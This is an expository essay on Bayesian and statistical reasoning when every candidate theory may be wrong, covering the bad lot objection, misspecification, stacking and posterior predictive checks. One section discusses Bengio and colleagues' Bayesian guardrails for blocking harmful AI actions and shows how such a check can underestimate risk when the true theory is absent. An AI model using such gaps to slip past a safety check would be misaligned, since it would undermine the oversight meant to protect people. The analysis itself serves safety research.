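In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén distinguishes philosophers who think the bad lot objection is simply a mistake from those who think the rule of inference needs changing. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, traces the objection to the idea that the true explanation is always more likely to be off the list of proposed explanations than on it. The history of science doesn't establish such a strong claim, but van Fraassen seems to need much less. If the person drawing the inference has no reason to think the truth is on the list, the inference already lacks a premise. Another reply is that incomplete lists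 cause trouble for every form of inference, so it is unfair to single out inference to the best explanation. That may be right, but an automated system would still need a reason to think the truth is on its list before calling a question settled.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead changes the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means fairly late in an inquiry. An automated system could do something similar by generating explanations until new ones stop appearing. That would improve on starting with two theories and choosing the better one, but it offers less protection against explanations that are hard to find, as general relativity was in 1859.

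### When somebody proposes a new theory

Bayes' rule has no step for adding a theory to the list. A theory missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. If the list includes a catch-all hypothesis, a new theory can take its probability from the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors can now consider it separately as a cause of symptoms they would previously have attributed to something not on their list.

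The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle for setting the new probabilities, called "reverse Bayesianism". Under this principle, the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to one another when a new one appears. In the example above, A would stay eight times as probable as B, however much probability the new possibility took.

Wenmackers and Romeijn apply the same principle to scientific hypotheses, using the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for *Salmonella*. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes tested are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, carelessness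 is now more than three million times as probable as care, and an inspector who considered only these two would be practically certain that the kitchen was careless.

But 0.00032 is still tiny. The inspector now wonders whether the test strips themselves were contaminated, in which case all five would have come out positive with probability 1. If the new hypothesis gets the same prior as the others, it ends up 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. (A contaminated sauce on all five dishes would also explain the result, and is still in the catch-all.)

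When Wenmackers and Romeijn add the new hypothesis, they write the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown symbols, which cancel whenever the inspector compares stated hypotheses. Between such additions, the inspector can leave the catch-all out and reason as usual. Every probability is conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses, a limitation they openly accept. A system can therefore use their method to fit in a new theory, but not to get an absolute probability that its list is complete.

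The method also requires a prior for a hypothesis that the inspector thought of only after seeing the results. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information, which can change the result a lot. If only one pack of strips in 10,000 is contaminated, the probability of the contaminated-strip hypothesis ends up at about 38% instead of nearly 100%. A language model can easily invent a story that makes any result certain, so without a constraint like this it would always rank its latest story highest.

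The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can rightly change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In the inspector's case, positive results from contaminated strips are not evidence about the kitchen. Once the inspector is nearly sure that the strips were contaminated, the odds of "careless" against "careful" should fall from three million to one back to roughly even. Wenmackers and Romeijn can get this answer only by treating the original hypotheses as "careless kitchen *and* working strips" and "careful kitchen *and* working strips". An automated system that had not recorded the assumption that the strips worked would preserve the wrong ratio.

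Their framework also deliberately leaves out the decision to look for a new theory. The low likelihoods were a hint that the inspector should look for one, but the idea of contaminated strips had to come from somewhere else.

### How much a failed search proves

Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found a good alternative. This is partly why particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass, long before the Large Hadron Collider could test it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that such reasoning can be sound.

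They start with the unknown number of theories that would meet the field's requirements, fit the existing data, and make predictions that future experiments could tell apart. They assume that having more such theories never makes a search for alternatives more likely to fail, and never makes scientists more likely to have already found an adequate theory, meaning one that agrees with all past and future observations. As long as having more theories makes both less likely for at least some numbers of alternatives, a failed search makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, and so that the current theory is adequate. The proof allows for infinitely many alternatives, provided nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

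The theorem shows that the support is above zero, but how far above is disputed. Dawid and colleagues have themselves written that it may be negligible. Tushar Menon argued that it is significant only with implausible priors. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field.

The support can certainly be large under favorable assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious rival exists, and that any one search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If ten independent searches all fail, the probability of a rival is

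0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

But Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people searching. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case each search has a 90% chance of finding a rival if one exists, or hard, in which case the chance is 1%. Ten failures then lower the probability that a rival exists only from 50% to 31%, and raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 66%. Their proof assumes that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014) examines this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proves a more general version of the theorem.

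Copies of one AI model also share blind spots. In the extreme case, each copy still has a 50% chance of finding a rival, but all ten find it or miss it together, so ten failures count as one:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3, or about 33%.

Most groups of searchers would fall in between. In every row of the next table, a single search has a 50% chance of finding a rival that exists. The rows differ only in how many of the possible rivals no searcher can find. For the other rivals, the searches are independent.

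| Possible rivals that every searcher misses | How often two searchers both miss an existing rival | Probability of a rival after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 28% | 9% |
| 25% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% (identical copies) | 50% | 33% |

If the searchers share a blind spot covering just a tenth of the possible rivals, the final figure rises from 0.1% to 9%. A designer could not detect the blind spot from an individual searcher's success rate, which is 50% either way. The designer could instead withhold some known theories from pairs of searchers and count how often both members of a pair fail to come up with them. Both would fail 25% of the time without the blind spot and 28% with it, so the test would need many trials to distinguish the two. Researchers who measure the diversity of AI-generated hypotheses also have to judge whether differently worded ideas are the same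 idea.

### A safety guarantee that needs the true theory

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of coauthors want to use Bayesian reasoning to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of possible theories of the world, one of which is right, without knowing which. Averaging the theories' estimates of a risk could hide a high estimate from the right theory. The highest estimate in the set can never be lower than the right theory's estimate, so an action is safe if even its highest risk estimate is acceptably low. This works only if the right theory is in the set.

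The mathematics still assumes that the set of theories is finite or countable, contains the true theory, and gives it a prior above zero. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed process, a sufficiently cautious choice of theory gives an upper limit on the true risk after enough observations, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

For data from a changing process, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total down to and including that theory. If

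α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the group, and the highest risk estimate in the group is at least as high as the true risk. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05. A true theory with a prior of 0.01 would then require α to be below 0.0005. If its prior is zero, no α is small enough.

They tested the idea in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where too large a reward caused an explosion. The agent initially gave equal probability to all 1,024 possible settings of the hidden reward rule, including the true one. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with very little reward. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions.

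If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the paper notes, belief generally collects on whichever listed theories come closest to the truth in predicting the observations. This does not restore the guarantee, because a theory can predict the observations closely and still be badly wrong about the harm. Suppose the leveling-off curve from the earlier example describes a drug's effect, and a response below 60 would harm the patient. A guardrail that relied on the fitted straight line would approve a dose of 100, because the line predicts a response of 93, but the true response is 50. The paper lists as an open problem whether bounds based on partial explanations could remove the need for one completely correct model.

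A more recent paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language, without pursuing goals of its own. The design still requires at least one correct model in the class, and every model in the class has a prior above zero, but it tries to make the requirement easier to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues think the class includes a correct model because models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model.

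A system that can express a theory may still give it a prior too small to be useful. The proposed prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description. If it halves with every extra bit, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, or about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰. The 2024 guarantee would then require an α below about 4 × 10⁻³², and a guardrail that took account of such improbable theories might never approve anything.

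The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper avoids this by giving a different guarantee. It limits the chance that training produces a predictor that would allow serious harm, as judged by the ideal posterior rather than by the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not settle whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. No real system could calculate the posterior exactly, either. For difficult questions, their system uses a component called the Explainer to propose a small set of possibly relevant statements, then averages over them. A theory with a positive prior in the mathematics contributes nothing to that average if the Explainer never proposes it.

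## How inference behaves when every candidate theory is wrong

A system that leaves out the catch-all hypothesis reasons as if one of its listed theories were true. If none of them is, more data can still make the system nearly certain of a theory that is only less wrong than the others.

### Is the true model on the list?

Statisticians distinguish three situations. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines them, following earlier work by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. The M in each situation's name stands for the list of models.

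In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one. The simulated game in which Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail was M-closed, because the agent started with all 1,024 possible reward rules. In an M-complete problem, researchers have a model they believe but work with simpler ones for convenience. An engineer may accept the full equations for air flowing around a wing and still use a rough formula for lift, because solving the equations takes too long. In an M-open problem, researchers know that the true model is not on the list, and they cannot write it down. Statisticians do not entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open problems, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes.

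An engineer can check a rough formula against the full equations, but astronomers studying Mercury in 1859 had no better theory and could check Newton's law only against the data. King considers scientific discovery generally M-open because the available models are provisional approximations.

### The least bad candidate

To say which of several wrong models is least wrong, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true process gives outcome x the probability g(x) and a model gives it f(x), the divergence is

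D = sum over all outcomes x of g(x) × ln[g(x) / f(x)].

In words, D is the average amount by which the log probability of an outcome under the truth exceeds its log probability under the model. It is zero if the model matches the truth exactly, and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.4,

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.0204.

That small amount adds up with every toss. After 1,000 tosses, the data are typically about 700 million times more probable under the fair-coin model than under the model with 0.4.

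A set of candidate models is misspecified when none of them matches the process that produced the data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence from that process. The economist Halbert White proved a related result in 1982 for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable. The fitted values settle on those with the smallest divergence, which statisticians call "pseudo-true". White also showed that the usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted value can be wrong under misspecification, and he gave a corrected one. The corrected formula measures uncertainty about the pseudo-true value, which may be far from the real one.

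The leveling-off curve y = 100x/(100 + x) illustrates this. Its slope at very small x is 1. Suppose a system fits a straight line through zero to 10,000 measurements, 1,000 at each whole number from 1 to 10, with noise of 1 unit as before. It will typically report a slope of about 0.927, with a 95% range of 0.924 to 0.931. It will then predict a value between 92.4 and 93.1 at x = 100, where the true value is 50. With that many measurements, a test for curvature would easily detect it, but fitting a slope doesn't include such a test.

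### A fair coin and two wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, examine a case in which two candidates are equally wrong. The coin is fair. One model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the other gives it 0.4, and each has a prior of one half. Every head is 1.5 times as probable under the first model as under the second, and every tail is 1.5 times as probable under the second, so

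ln(posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.4) = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5.

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the model with 0.6 by 1.5, so a lead of 12 in either direction gives one model a probability above 99%. The typical size of the lead grows as the square root of the number of tosses, so it is about 100 after 10,000 tosses. A run with 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, which is ordinary for a fair coin, gives odds of about 400 quadrillion to one in favor of the model with 0.6.

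| Tosses | Runs in which one wrong model has a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Half of these runs favor one model and half the other. The posterior is correct under the assumption that the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, because 5,050 heads would then be overwhelming evidence for 0.6. But a coin with a bias of 0.6 should give about 6,000 heads, and 5,050 is 19 standard deviations below that. A posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, would therefore reject both models.

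If one model is slightly less wrong, it eventually wins, but this can take a long time. When Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6, the average log odds in its favor grow by about 0.0074 per toss. After 1,000 tosses the average is 7.4, but the standard deviation between runs is about 11.5. In 14.8% of such runs the worse model gets a posterior above 99%. This happens more than 1% of the time for every number of tosses between 36 and 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises because the two models err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compare 0.4 with 0.42, both too low, the better model wins without trouble.

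A wrong assumption about noise can also produce false certainty. Suppose a system tests whether a balance reads too high or too low, when the balance is accurate. If the system uses the correct noise level, it will assign more than 99% probability to one of the two answers in about 2% of data sets. If it assumes the noise is a third of its real size, one of the cases Yang and Zhu consider, this rises to about 44%. Taking more readings does not lower either figure.

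### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem with the Bayesian methods biologists often use to compare evolutionary trees. These trees show the order in which species split from their common ancestors, which biologists work out from DNA. The best tree's posterior is so often 100% that many biologists print the figure only when it is lower. But different models of how DNA changes can give conflicting trees from the same data, each with an extremely high posterior, and these trees cannot all be right.

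Each candidate in such an analysis combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. If the model of DNA change is wrong, every candidate is wrong, including the one with the right tree. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species with a known tree in which two splits came very close together. Some positions in the simulated DNA changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that they all changed at the same rate. A wrong tree got a posterior above 99% in 3.8% of the data sets with 1,000 positions and in 16.6% of those with 10,000. The analysis settles on the true tree if the data keep growing, but over this range more data made confident errors more common.

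Yang and Zhu grant that it may be legitimate to blame biologists for leaving the true model off the list, but they argue that biologists have spent decades developing richer models and that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the ones it is given. In the coin example, adding a fair coin to the list solves the problem. The equivalent for trees is to give some prior probability to a tree in which several species split at the same moment. Such a split may be biologically implausible, and the results then depend heavily on the prior.

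### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

Scientists who use computer simulations often know that the simulation is imperfect without knowing how to correct it. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed including the imperfection in the statistical model:

measurement at x = simulator's output at x, given its parameters θ + δ(x) + noise.

The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator at its best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves, usually smooth ones. The data then update beliefs about the simulator's parameters and the discrepancy together.

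Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested this approach in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), using the example of a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator multiplied effort by a constant efficiency and ignored friction, so the real output fell further below the simulated output as effort increased. When they left out the discrepancy, the estimated efficiency was wrong, and more observations increased confidence in the wrong value. Adding a flexible discrepancy gave good predictions within the measured range, but they recovered the true efficiency only when the prior also included realistic information about the discrepancy's shape.

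The leveling-off curve shows why they needed that information. Suppose the scientific question is how strongly y responds at very small x, where the true slope is 1. A slope of 1 fits the data perfectly if the discrepancy is −x²/(100 + x), but so does a slope of 0.93 with a much smaller discrepancy. The measurements determine only the sum of the line and the discrepancy, so the prior has to determine how to divide it. A default prior that prefers small discrepancies will tend to favor the wrong slope, 0.93.

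Now suppose a chemist knows that the discrepancy shrinks faster than x as x approaches zero, so the system models it as a constant times x². With the same 10,000 measurements, the fitted slope will typically be 0.996, with a 95% range of about 0.98 to 1.01. This range is four times as wide as the straight-line model's, but it contains the true value.

The same fit fails badly outside the measured range. At x = 100 it predicts about 12, with a 95% range from −2 to 27, but the true value is 50. The chemist's knowledge was accurate for small x, where the discrepancy grows roughly as x², but it stops being accurate as the curve levels off. Adding a discrepancy term can therefore help an automated research system avoid some false precision, but the system needs a source of knowledge about how its simulator fails in the range where it makes predictions.

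### Learning more slowly

Another remedy is to make the system learn less from each observation. In a tempered posterior, the likelihood is raised to a power between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʳ.

With r = 0.1 in the coin example, a model needs a lead of 114 instead of 12 to get above 99%. The share of runs with a posterior that extreme is then about 26% instead of 91% after 10,000 tosses, but it reaches about 91% after a million. Tempering therefore only delays false certainty, unless r keeps shrinking as the data grow. The system also still approaches the same wrong answer. The range for the straight line's slope would be wider but still centered near 0.93.

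Choosing r is also difficult. A small r protects against a bad model but wastes data if the model is good, and the system doesn't know whether its model is good. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, describe selecting learning rates as known to be difficult.

### Combining models for prediction

Stacking gives up on the question of which model is true. It predicts with a weighted average of the models, and chooses the weights that best predict each observation from all the others. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the weights maximize

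sum over observations i of ln[w₁ × P(yᵢ | other data, model 1) + w₂ × P(yᵢ | other data, model 2) + ...].

After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses of the coin, stacking gives a weight of 0.525 to the model that sets the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.475 to the model that sets it at 0.4. The weighted average is 0.505, very close to the true value of 0.5, although each model is off by 0.1. If the two models had been 0.6 and 0.7, no weighted average could have reached 0.5, and stacking would have put all the weight on 0.6. The weights are also not probabilities that a model is true, so a system that reported a 52.5% chance that the coin's bias is 0.6 would be misreading them.

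*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested stacking on models written by AI. From a written description of a problem, a language model wrote 250 candidate statistical models as programs, and the researchers kept the distinct ones that ran. The three tasks were to predict what wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes cost US counties each year. Each task had data from 20 counties for fitting and 10 more for testing.

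Ordinary Bayesian averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. With only 20 data points, it put between 99.8% and 100% of the weight on a single model in every task. Stacking divided the weight between two or three models, and for hurricanes it gave almost none to the model that Bayesian averaging had favored. The two methods predicted the test counties about equally well, so Bayesian averaging's near-certainty did not reflect a clear advantage in prediction. The test covered only ten counties, and Bhide and colleagues add that they have not shown that the stacking weights measure the true uncertainty. Writing 250 models did not prevent overconfidence, and stacking could only combine the models that the language model had proposed.

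### Using a mixture to detect a bad model

Several groups of statisticians published work in 2025 and 2026 on "prediction-oriented" posteriors, which can show that a model is wrong as well as make its predictions less confident. Suppose half the participants in a psychology experiment count favorable ratings and half weight them by reliability, as in AutoCog's task, but the model assumes that everyone uses the same strategy, set by one parameter. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior concentrates on a single compromise value that may not describe any participant. A prediction-oriented posterior can stay spread over several values, because the method scores how well the mixture of those values predicts each choice.

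The two methods differ in the order of two operations. For a spread of parameter values Q, they score the fit to the data as follows:

- ordinary posterior: sum over observations of the average over Q of ln P(y | θ)
- prediction-oriented posterior: sum over observations of ln of the average over Q of P(y | θ)

Both scores also penalize Q for moving away from the prior. Under the ordinary score, a parameter value that makes some observations very improbable counts heavily against Q. Under the prediction-oriented score, other values in the mixture can compensate by giving those observations higher probability.

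Liu and colleagues use this difference to test a model. If the model is right, the two methods should make nearly the same predictions once there are enough data, but if it is wrong, their predictions will often still differ. They simulate many data sets from the fitted model and measure the gap in each to find out how large a gap could arise by chance. The test does not require a rival theory, and a system whose model fails the test can still use the mixture for predictions.

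In simulations, the test detected misspecification. The proof that it keeps false alarms at the intended rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters. The proof also depends on a condition about how fast the prediction-oriented posterior narrows, which is not yet well understood. The method requires observations that are independent given the experimental conditions. In one application, mapping the ground beneath a network of earthquake sensors, repeating the analysis on many simulated data sets would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead compared the two posteriors by eye and could tell correctly recorded sensor positions from wrong ones.

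A mixture can reveal a gap only if it predicts better than the best single parameter value. For the leveling-off curve measured only up to x = 10, the best straight line is so close to the truth that mixing lines with different slopes would hardly improve the predictions, so the test would probably miss the gap.

### How well scientists have judged their own errors

Physicists have long published uncertainty ranges with their measurements, and later measurements show how good those ranges were. Each range depends on a model of the apparatus. When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge with oil drops, he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. As with the slope of the straight line, more data would have made his answer more precise but no closer to the truth. Fifteen years later, his 1912 result turned out to be off by 0.6%, three times its stated standard deviation.

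Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002) measured coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, using later and better values as a stand-in for the truth. The blog Overcoming Bias reports the study's main figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside the 98% range, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes one exception. Measurements comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, should have given a ratio of 1, and the results clustered around 1 so closely that the odds against it were 200 to 1.

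The exception suggests that experimenters who know what answer to expect tend to find it. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* details a clearer case, the speed of light. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the best measurements and recommended 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The accepted value today is about 299,792, four standard deviations away. Yet the measurements Birge relied on had seemed unusually trustworthy, because six investigators using four methods had obtained eight results that agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. Birge later suggested that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for sources of error until the result comes close, and then stops looking.

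Settling on the official value for the speed of light was premature closure, and agreement between methods hid the error. Wartime engineers noticed it because British and American radar systems calculated an aircraft's position from the travel time of radio signals, and the official value gave consistently wrong distances. More precise laboratory measurements then confirmed a higher speed.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, shows that the problem extends beyond a few constants. It compares pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If stated uncertainties were accurate and errors were normally distributed, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties and about one in two million by more than 5.

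| Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The comparisons between laboratories show the most disagreement. Each laboratory measured the same thing without knowing the others' results or what value to expect. The greater disagreement fits Birge's explanation, though the laboratories also varied in quality. Some causes of error would have been hard to anticipate. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, for example, current leaking from local railway lines disturbed the magnets for years before physicists identified the cause.

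The record matters for recognizing incomplete theories because a discrepancy counts against a theory only if the stated errors are right. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (López-Corredoira, 2024) applies this reasoning to a current dispute over the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. In 2019, measurements of stars and exploding stars gave 74.0, while a calculation from the oldest light in the universe, using the standard theory of cosmology, gave 67.4. The difference was 4.4 standard deviations, and many physicists took it as a sign that the standard theory leaves something out.

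López-Corredoira collected 163 values published between 1976 and 2019 and found that 11.7% were more than 3 standard deviations from the weighted average, compared with an expected 0.27%. Based on that record, a stated discrepancy of 4.4 standard deviations is as likely as a correctly estimated one of 2.1, which happens by chance about one time in 28. López-Corredoira concludes that the theory may be fine and the error estimates too small.

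This calculation assumes that today's astronomers misjudge their errors as badly as those of the 1970s did. That assumption is open to the same dispute as Fahrbach's argument about whether past theories are a guide to present ones. The calculation also counts all the scatter as measurement error. If the theory is incomplete, some of the recent scatter could come from the missing physics, and correcting for it would hide the evidence. An automated research system could widen its error ranges in the same way, using its own past mistakes. It would raise fewer false alarms but would also need stronger evidence to detect a real gap.

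## Testing a theory without a rival to compare it with

A coin model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 predicts about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. If 5,050 come up, that is strong evidence against the model, even if no one has considered that the coin might be fair. A posterior predictive check generalizes this comparison. It needs only one model and the data, so an automated research system can run it on its best theory even when every other theory it has considered is worse.

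### Fit, simulate, choose a statistic, compare

The check has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the data, which gives a posterior over its parameters.
2. Draw parameter values from the posterior and use them to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one.
3. Choose a statistic, a single number that summarizes some feature of a data set.
4. Calculate the statistic for the real data and for each simulated data set. The share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one is the p-value. If it is very small, the fitted model hardly ever produces data like the real data in that respect.

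Suppose a biologist counts mutant colonies in 50 dishes of bacteria and finds an average of 4 per dish, with a variance of 9. The simplest model, a Poisson distribution, treats mutations as independent events with the same rate in every dish, which makes the variance equal to the mean. In data sets simulated from this model, the ratio of variance to mean is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The observed ratio is 2.25, about six standard deviations above that. The biologist now knows that the dishes differ more than the model allows, even without a theory of why.

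The result depends heavily on step 3. If the biologist had chosen the average count as the statistic, the simulated averages would have centered on 4, because fitting sets the model's rate to the observed average. The model would have passed no matter what the 50 counts were.

The order of the residuals can be more revealing than their size. Suppose a system fits a curve to twenty measurements and every residual is small enough for noise to explain. The first ten are positive and the last ten are negative. Statisticians call an unbroken stretch of one sign a run, so there are two runs here. If the signs came in random order, the expected number would be

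2 × 10 × 10 / 20 + 1 = 11.

Only two of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten plus signs and ten minus signs have two runs, so the probability of getting two runs by chance is about 1 in 92,000. Something other than noise is pushing the early measurements up and the late ones down. It could be a missing mechanism or an instrument that drifted during the experiment.

The straight line fitted to the leveling-off curve shows how much the choice of statistic matters. With 10,000 measurements between x = 1 and x = 10, the line's error adds about 1.2% to the variance of the residuals. That variance would differ by about 1.4% between data sets anyway, so the error probably wouldn't show up in a check of the total scatter. Averaging the 1,000 residuals at each x reduces the noise to about 0.03. The average residual is then about 0.14 above zero at x = 4 (more than four standard deviations) and about 0.18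 below zero at x = 10 (more than five).

### Should a theory face tests without a rival?

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that model checking is an essential part of Bayesian statistics, although many Bayesians see no place for it. Gelman and Shalizi write that, in their experience, there are always plausible models that nobody had thought of, and they don't think a catch-all hypothesis solves this problem.

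Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the survey results, the fitted curves didn't match them. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election, they wanted to look at ethnic groups separately, and the second model failed too, so they expanded it again.

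Salmon, following Kuhn, held that scientists never completely abandon a theory until they have a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi point out that scientists can know a theory is in serious trouble well before they have one, as physicists did with Newtonian physics around 1900. These claims are compatible, since a physicist could keep calculating orbits with Newton's law while being sure that it would have to change.

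With enough data, nearly any model will fail some check, so learning that a model is false is not very useful. Gelman and Shalizi want to know how it fails, and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. Passing a check is also weak evidence that a model is free of a particular error, unless the model would probably have failed the check if it had that error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a check that meets this condition "severe", and the biologist's check on the average count was not severe at all.

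One objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it. Suppose a theory predicts that a quantity is near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and an instrument whose noise also has a standard deviation of 1 reads 4. Before fitting, the theory gives a reading of 4 or more a probability of about 0.2%. Fitting moves the estimate halfway to the reading, to 2, and the fitted model then gives a reading that high a probability of about 5%. The reading is now much less surprising because the model was fitted to the observation that should have counted against it. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) explains that this double use of the data makes the checks too lenient, so they miss misspecification.

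The obvious remedy is to check the model on data that weren't used to fit it, as *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) recommends. But splitting the data leaves less for both fitting and checking. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* proves that a check based on a single split can keep missing some wrong models no matter how much data there is, and offers a version that combines several splits to avoid this.

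*Comment* (Gelman, 2008), a reply to two statisticians who had proposed different checks, doesn't accept that a check should aim for a fixed rejection rate. Gelman argues that the model is wrong anyway, so a check should explore how it differs from the data. That is reasonable for a statistician studying graphs. But an automated research system that rewrites its theory after every alarm needs a known false-alarm rate, so held-out data suit it better. If it repeats the check after each new batch of data, it also needs a sequential test, which limits false alarms no matter how many times the check is run.

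A deeper objection is that a check can reveal only the kinds of failure that its statistic responds to. *Learning New Physics from a Machine* (D'Agnolo and Wulzer, 2018) calls a model-independent test "an ill-defined concept in statistics", because testing one hypothesis always requires another to compare it with. The biologist who chose the ratio of variance to mean was in effect testing the Poisson model against models with more variation between dishes. But the alternative does not have to be a scientific theory. D'Agnolo and Wulzer use a flexible mathematical function with no physics in it. A system therefore needs some idea of what a failure might look like, but not a theory that explains it.

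### Limits of testing without assumptions

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, prove that there are limits to how far a system can avoid even that by testing for every possible failure at once. They ask when data can show that every model in a class is wrong, meaning that none predicts without error, assuming only that the observations are independent draws from the process behind the data.

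The answer depends on how flexible the class is. If no model in it can fit all n data points exactly, the data can always show that every model is wrong. If the class is flexible enough to fit any N points exactly, then for any valid test

chance of detecting that all the models are wrong ≤ α + n²/(2N),

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 100 data points, a class that can fit a million points and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance is at most 5.5%. The test would do almost as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

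There is no general rule between n and roughly n². For example, some function that takes at most 1,000 different values, with steps anywhere, will fit any 100 points exactly, so a good fit can't be used to test this class of functions. But if one of these functions were exactly right, the measured quantity could take at most 1,000 values, and 100 readings would include at least one repeat more than 99% of the time. A hundred different readings are therefore good evidence against all these functions. For linear models, by contrast, Müller and colleagues show that an assumption-free test is usually hopeless when there are many more adjustable coefficients than data points.

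Computer programs of unlimited length can fit any data set, so if a system writes its theories as such programs, no test could show, without further assumptions, that its hypothesis space lacks a good theory. It is much easier to show that the system's current program predicts badly, because new data are enough. A system can therefore find out that its theory has failed without finding out whether it needs a better program or a new kind of theory. Assuming that the true law is smooth or has a short description makes more tests possible, but their results depend on that assumption.

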